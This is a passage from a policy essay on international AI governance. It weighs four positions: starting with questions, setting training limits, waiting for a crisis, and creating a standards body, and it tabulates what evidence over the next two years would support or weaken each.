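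As with the halts in biology, someone must be responsible for deciding when a trigger has been met, and the measure must mean the same thing for everyone. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But the score depends on which text the testers choose and how a model divides it into pieces, so the same number could allow one company much more than another. The seismic limit that American and Soviet negotiators discussed in 1960 had the same flaw.

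In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson works on one of the missing definitions, how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. Even a perfect definition would not answer the objection in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that neither Washington nor Beijing trusts the other to stop when the trigger is met.

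The last reply accepts much of the crisis argument. If governments act only after a shock, they will use whatever is ready, as the nuclear accident negotiators did with the experts' definition. The FATF already had members and procedures in September 2001, and according to Trager it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks. Scher and colleagues say much the same about their own draft, which they want ready when leaders decide to act. The two camps should be able to work together here, since a treaty text needs definitions, which are of little use without it.

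But the accident convention only required states to report accidents and didn't limit how they built or ran reactors. A reporting rule for AI prepared in advance would probably be as easy to adopt after a shock, whereas a halt to training would still require the leading powers to give up the main thing they are racing for.

### What evidence would decide between them?

These positions make different predictions, and events in the next two years could test several of them.

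| Position | Would gain support if | Would lose support if |
|---|---|---|
| Start with questions | A major power changes its position because of a finding, without a new incident | Another year of reports brings no shared definition of an AI incident |
| Start with a limit | Washington or Beijing seriously negotiates over one, or the calculation needed for a dangerous model falls quickly | Progress slows, or governments will discuss limits only after a joint assessment |
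| A crisis is needed | A serious incident leads to a binding rule within months | States adopt a rule in a quiet period, or a disaster brings none |
| A standards body | Countries that make chips or buy AI agree to turn away products that fall short | They join but exempt American and Chinese companies |

The table lists the incidents of 2026 as too small to settle the crisis argument, which gives that argument the benefit of the doubt. The table also can't completely separate the two positions. If a rule follows a disaster and uses definitions that experts had already prepared, supporters of starting with questions and supporters of the crisis argument will both cite it as evidence. To tell the positions apart, researchers would have to compare incidents for which governments had a text ready with similar incidents for which they had none.

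The dispute about pace is easier to settle than the others. Much of the evidence in the British letter comes from the companies' own estimates. Governments could ask their own evaluators to repeat METR's study every few months with full access, and agree beforehand on how much acceleration would justify a limit. If the doubled rate proved temporary, there would be time for a two-year inquiry. If it kept rising, Scher and colleagues would have a much stronger case for setting a crude limit first and correcting it later. Neither government could repeat the study with the version of the report that Anthropic has released.
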